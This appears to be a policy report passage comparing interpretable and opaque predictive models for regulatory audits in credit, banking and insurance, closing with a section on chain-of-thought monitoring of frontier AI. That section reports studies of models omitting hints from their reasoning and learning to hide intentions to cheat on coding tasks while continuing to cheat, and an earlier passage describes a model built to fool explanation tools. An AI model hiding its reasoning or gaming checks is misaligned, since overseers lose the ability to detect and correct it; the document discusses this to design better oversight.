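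Rudin also argues that readable models can be more accurate, because people who understand a model can correct its data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1 percent. By interpreting the results, the researchers found errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. Fixing these improved the predictions much more than changing the algorithm did.

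Blattner and colleagues' own figures partly support her. The figures show how often each method ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random one who defaulted. With all 518 variables, this was 86.7 percent for boosted trees and 86.3 percent for logistic regression, which gives each variable a weight. Most of the simple models' loss therefore came from restricting them to five variables. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) reports that an older comparison of 41 methods found a larger advantage for methods that combine many models, typically 3 to 5 percentage points on this measure.

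However, 518 weights are hard to interpret, and even a few can be misleading. One of Blattner and colleagues' regressions had only eight variables, but two of them recorded nearly the same thing, whether data about a recent credit card were missing. Their weights were about +9.50 and −9.49, which almost cancel out, so an inspector who looked at either one alone would think that missing data had an enormous effect.

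Additive models are a compromise that developers can use. They fit a separate curve for each variable, showing for instance how risk changes with age, and add up the results. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more variables, though their lead had narrowed over time.

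That review stopped in November 2024, and opaque methods have since improved a great deal. Tabular foundation models are trained in advance on huge numbers of mostly artificial tables. They can then make a prediction about a new case by reading it alongside a table of past cases, without further training. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets and found that the newest of these models predicted defaults best on average. They gained most where data were scarce or defaults rare.

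The public ranking *TabArena* (2025) shows how quickly this happened. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and methods that win on more datasets get higher ratings. In the first ranking, the best version of LightGBM, a popular form of boosted trees, was only 37 points behind the leader. By October 2026 it was almost 550 points behind, according to results in *TabAbax* (2026), a report on one of the new models. The Explainable Boosting Machine in the table below is an additive model that people can inspect. The last column gives each method's average gap to the best method on each dataset.

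| Method, October 2026 | Type | Elo rating | Gap to the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | Opaque | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| Explainable Boosting Machine, tuned | Inspectable | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear model, tuned | Inspectable | 988 | 33.8% |

Rudin's claim holds up fairly well against the boosted trees that were standard when she wrote. LightGBM would beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about 71 percent of datasets, but usually not by much. Kumo-Tabular would beat the Explainable Boosting Machine on about 98 percent, and by a larger margin. These are averages over 51 datasets from many fields, so they don't show how many heart attacks an inspectable triage model would miss at a particular hospital. The hospital would have to test both inspectable and opaque models on its own patients.

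The new models are also harder to audit in one respect. They read past cases each time they predict, so a hospital that adds or corrupts records changes its model's behaviour without changing the parameters. *TabAbax* warns that mislabelled records can silently make predictions worse. An audit would therefore have to cover the table of cases as well as the model. But Baesens and colleagues suggest that supervisors might have less to review if many banks used the same method.

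Even models with a reputation for transparency can be too intricate to check. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, notes that additive models that include pairs of variables often learn curves so irregular that practitioners cannot compare them with existing knowledge of the field. Koike forces each pair into a simple bell-like shape. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to the accuracy of the more intricate ones. A statute that only listed approved types of model would not distinguish models that people can read in practice from those they can read only in principle.

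It would also be hard to pick the right type for the list. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 inspectable methods on 216 datasets. A few methods consistently performed best at predicting a number, but no stable ranking emerged for sorting cases into two groups, as in predicting who will default.

Rudin has proposed that nobody use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision without first proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicted that such a rule would keep almost all opaque models out of these decisions. More developers could probably meet her test in 2026, given the accuracy gaps between opaque and interpretable models. A capacity condition, by contrast, would allow an opaque model that the regulator can audit even if a simpler one were just as accurate, and would exclude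 a much better model that the regulator can't audit.

### Banks, insurers and lenders

Financial firms have long been under pressure to use models that supervisors can follow. Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and since the 2000s many have used their own models, with a supervisor's approval, to calculate part of the requirement. A bank that gets approval can often hold less capital, so it has a strong reason to build a model the supervisor will accept.

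This arrangement failed for operational risk, which covers losses from events such as fraud and lawsuits. Under the advanced approach, banks had to estimate the annual loss they would exceed only once in a thousand years, usually from about a decade of data. Almost no evidence could show that such an estimate was wrong. Banks used very different methods, and supervisors could not tell whether one bank needed less capital because it was safer or because its model was more lenient.

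In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, decided to replace the advanced approach with a formula based mainly on a bank's income. Before any adjustment for past losses, the charge is 12 percent of the first €1 billion of an income-based indicator, 15 percent of the next €29 billion and 18 percent of the rest. A bank with an indicator of €2 billion therefore starts from €270 million. Any inspector can check that figure quickly, but two banks with the same income can get the same starting figure even if one has much better controls against fraud.

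The need for approval did not lead banks to a model of operational risk that was both sensitive and inspectable. Regulators eventually imposed a simple formula. With so few extreme losses to learn from, a good inspectable model may not have existed.

Models of credit risk remained in use, since banks see many more defaults than billion-euro frauds. In July 2025 the European Central Bank added machine learning to its guide on these models. The ECB expects banks to understand and explain machine-learning models adequately and to justify extra complexity with better performance. This is a mild version of Rudin's rule, with the burden of proof on the bank. Baesens and colleagues remark that linear models are still the closest thing to an industry standard for credit risk, despite years of studies in which boosted trees predicted better. Supervision is a plausible reason, but so are habit, cost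 and the older models' record through past recessions.

American insurance is a more useful comparison because regulators review only some of an insurer's models. Many states require insurers to file the models that set prices for car and home insurance. A small team at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators cooperate, reviews these models for states that ask. The association's guidance first covered generalised linear models, which typically multiply a base price by a factor for each characteristic of the customer, and later expanded to additive models and collections of decision trees.

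In the association's 2022 survey of 193 car insurers, 70 percent reported using or building AI for claims but only 27 percent for setting prices, as one would expect if review discourages opaque models. But review may not explain the whole gap, because handling claims involves photographs and free text, where neural networks have a large advantage. Some insurers also use a complex model privately to find which combinations of facts matter, then write the useful ones into the simple model they file. The hybrid credit models similarly add patterns found by decision trees to a readable logistic regression. A capacity condition should encourage these designs, because they keep much of the benefit of the opaque model and leave it out of the final decision.

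American lenders face a different kind of pressure, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons. In May 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated in a circular that lenders may not use an algorithm so complex that they cannot give accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons comes from the statute and its regulation, not the circular. It applies regardless of the regulator's capacity, and applicants can enforce it in court.

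Canada's federal financial regulator will apply new rules on the risks of models, including AI, from May 2027. Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, says banks and insurers have less than a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. Institutions will have to list their models, rate the risk of each and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. They do not need the regulator's permission to use a model, so a simple design mostly reduces their paperwork and does not let them deploy sooner.

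### Explanations that only reassure

A lender that must give people reasons for its decisions can build a readable model, or it can keep an opaque one and buy software that generates reasons. The second option is often cheaper, and it protects trade secrets. Rudin considers trade secrecy the main commercial obstacle to readable models, since a company would struggle to charge for a model made of three rules that anyone can copy. A capacity condition would strengthen the incentive to keep opaque models if regulators quickly approved any system that came with an explanation.

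Such explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin argues that they must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. If an explanation matches the triage model's output for 90 percent of patients, an emergency department with 80,000 patients a year would give 8,000 of them an explanation that doesn't match. Even when the two models give the same output, they may compute it differently. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history, so even a good approximation revealed little about how COMPAS works.

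An explanation can also look sensible but contain almost no information. Rudin shows maps of the parts of a photograph that influenced a neural network's decision. The map for the correct answer, "Siberian husky", looks essentially the same as the map for a wrong answer, "transverse flute".

A developer could go further and deceive the explanation software. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in 2020 with a model built to discriminate by race. Popular explanation tools feed a model many slightly altered records. The researchers' model detected these artificial records and used a harmless variable to score them, so the tools reported that variable instead of race.

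The regulator can avoid some of this by choosing the questions itself, since a vendor that chooses its own explanation has an incentive to pick a flattering one. In Blattner and colleagues' study, the regulator computes the summary and picks the variables, and it does best when it picks the ones related to group differences.

The regulator could better test whether a design deserves a faster audit by planting faults in some versions of the system. Half of its inspectors would get the system with the proposed explanations, and the other half would get only the system. If the explanations don't help inspectors find more faults or find them sooner, the vendor should wait as long as everyone else. This is worth checking because, in *AuditBench*, one tool meant to make models more honest led the investigator to find fewer faults.

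### Readable reasoning in frontier models

No frontier developer can give an inspector a short list of rules. The nearest equivalent is the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, describes this text as a new but fragile opportunity for oversight. When a task is so hard that a model must write down intermediate steps, a monitor can read them and may notice a plan to cheat.

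A model's written reasoning is incomplete, however. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and even less often on the harder of the two sets of questions. But a model that has been given the answer doesn't need to work it out in writing. Readable reasoning is probably better evidence about tasks that a model can't do without writing out its steps, and those include many where a hidden plan could do the most damage.

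Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding which model to release. They warned that several ordinary ways of improving a model could destroy this readability. Developers might reward correct answers so heavily that the reasoning drifts into private shorthand, or let models reason in internal numbers instead of words. In 2024, researchers at Meta had already built a small model that did the latter.

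Developers have mostly kept written reasoning, mainly because it makes models better at hard problems, but they have been less willing to show it. OpenAI has given users only summaries since it released its first reasoning model in 2024, and Anthropic switched from full text to summaries in 2025. Showing only summaries helps prevent competitors from training on the full text, but an auditor needs the full text. Developers also have less technical reason to keep written reasoning now, since newer models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 depend on it less.

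Keeping reasoning readable may be a smaller sacrifice than giving up a large model. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one while being easier to monitor. The longer reasoning takes extra computing power each time somebody uses the model, so without a rule, a developer that chooses this approach has higher costs than its rivals. If readable reasoning shortened the audit by even a few weeks, many developers would probably find the expense worthwhile, because their models age quickly.

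But rewarding reasoning that looks safe would be a mistake. In another OpenAI experiment, published in March 2025, researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to stop mentioning the intention and often went on cheating. A developer under pressure to pass an audit could unintentionally produce the same result, for example by discarding every model version whose reasoning alarmed the inspectors.

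A regulator should therefore give credit for readable reasoning only if the developer can show that it did not train the model to make that text look good. An inspector can't establish this from the finished model, because honest reasoning and well-disguised reasoning may read the same. The evidence is in the training records and with the engineers who decided what to reward. A capacity condition that covers frontier models would have to require developers to keep those records from the start of training.
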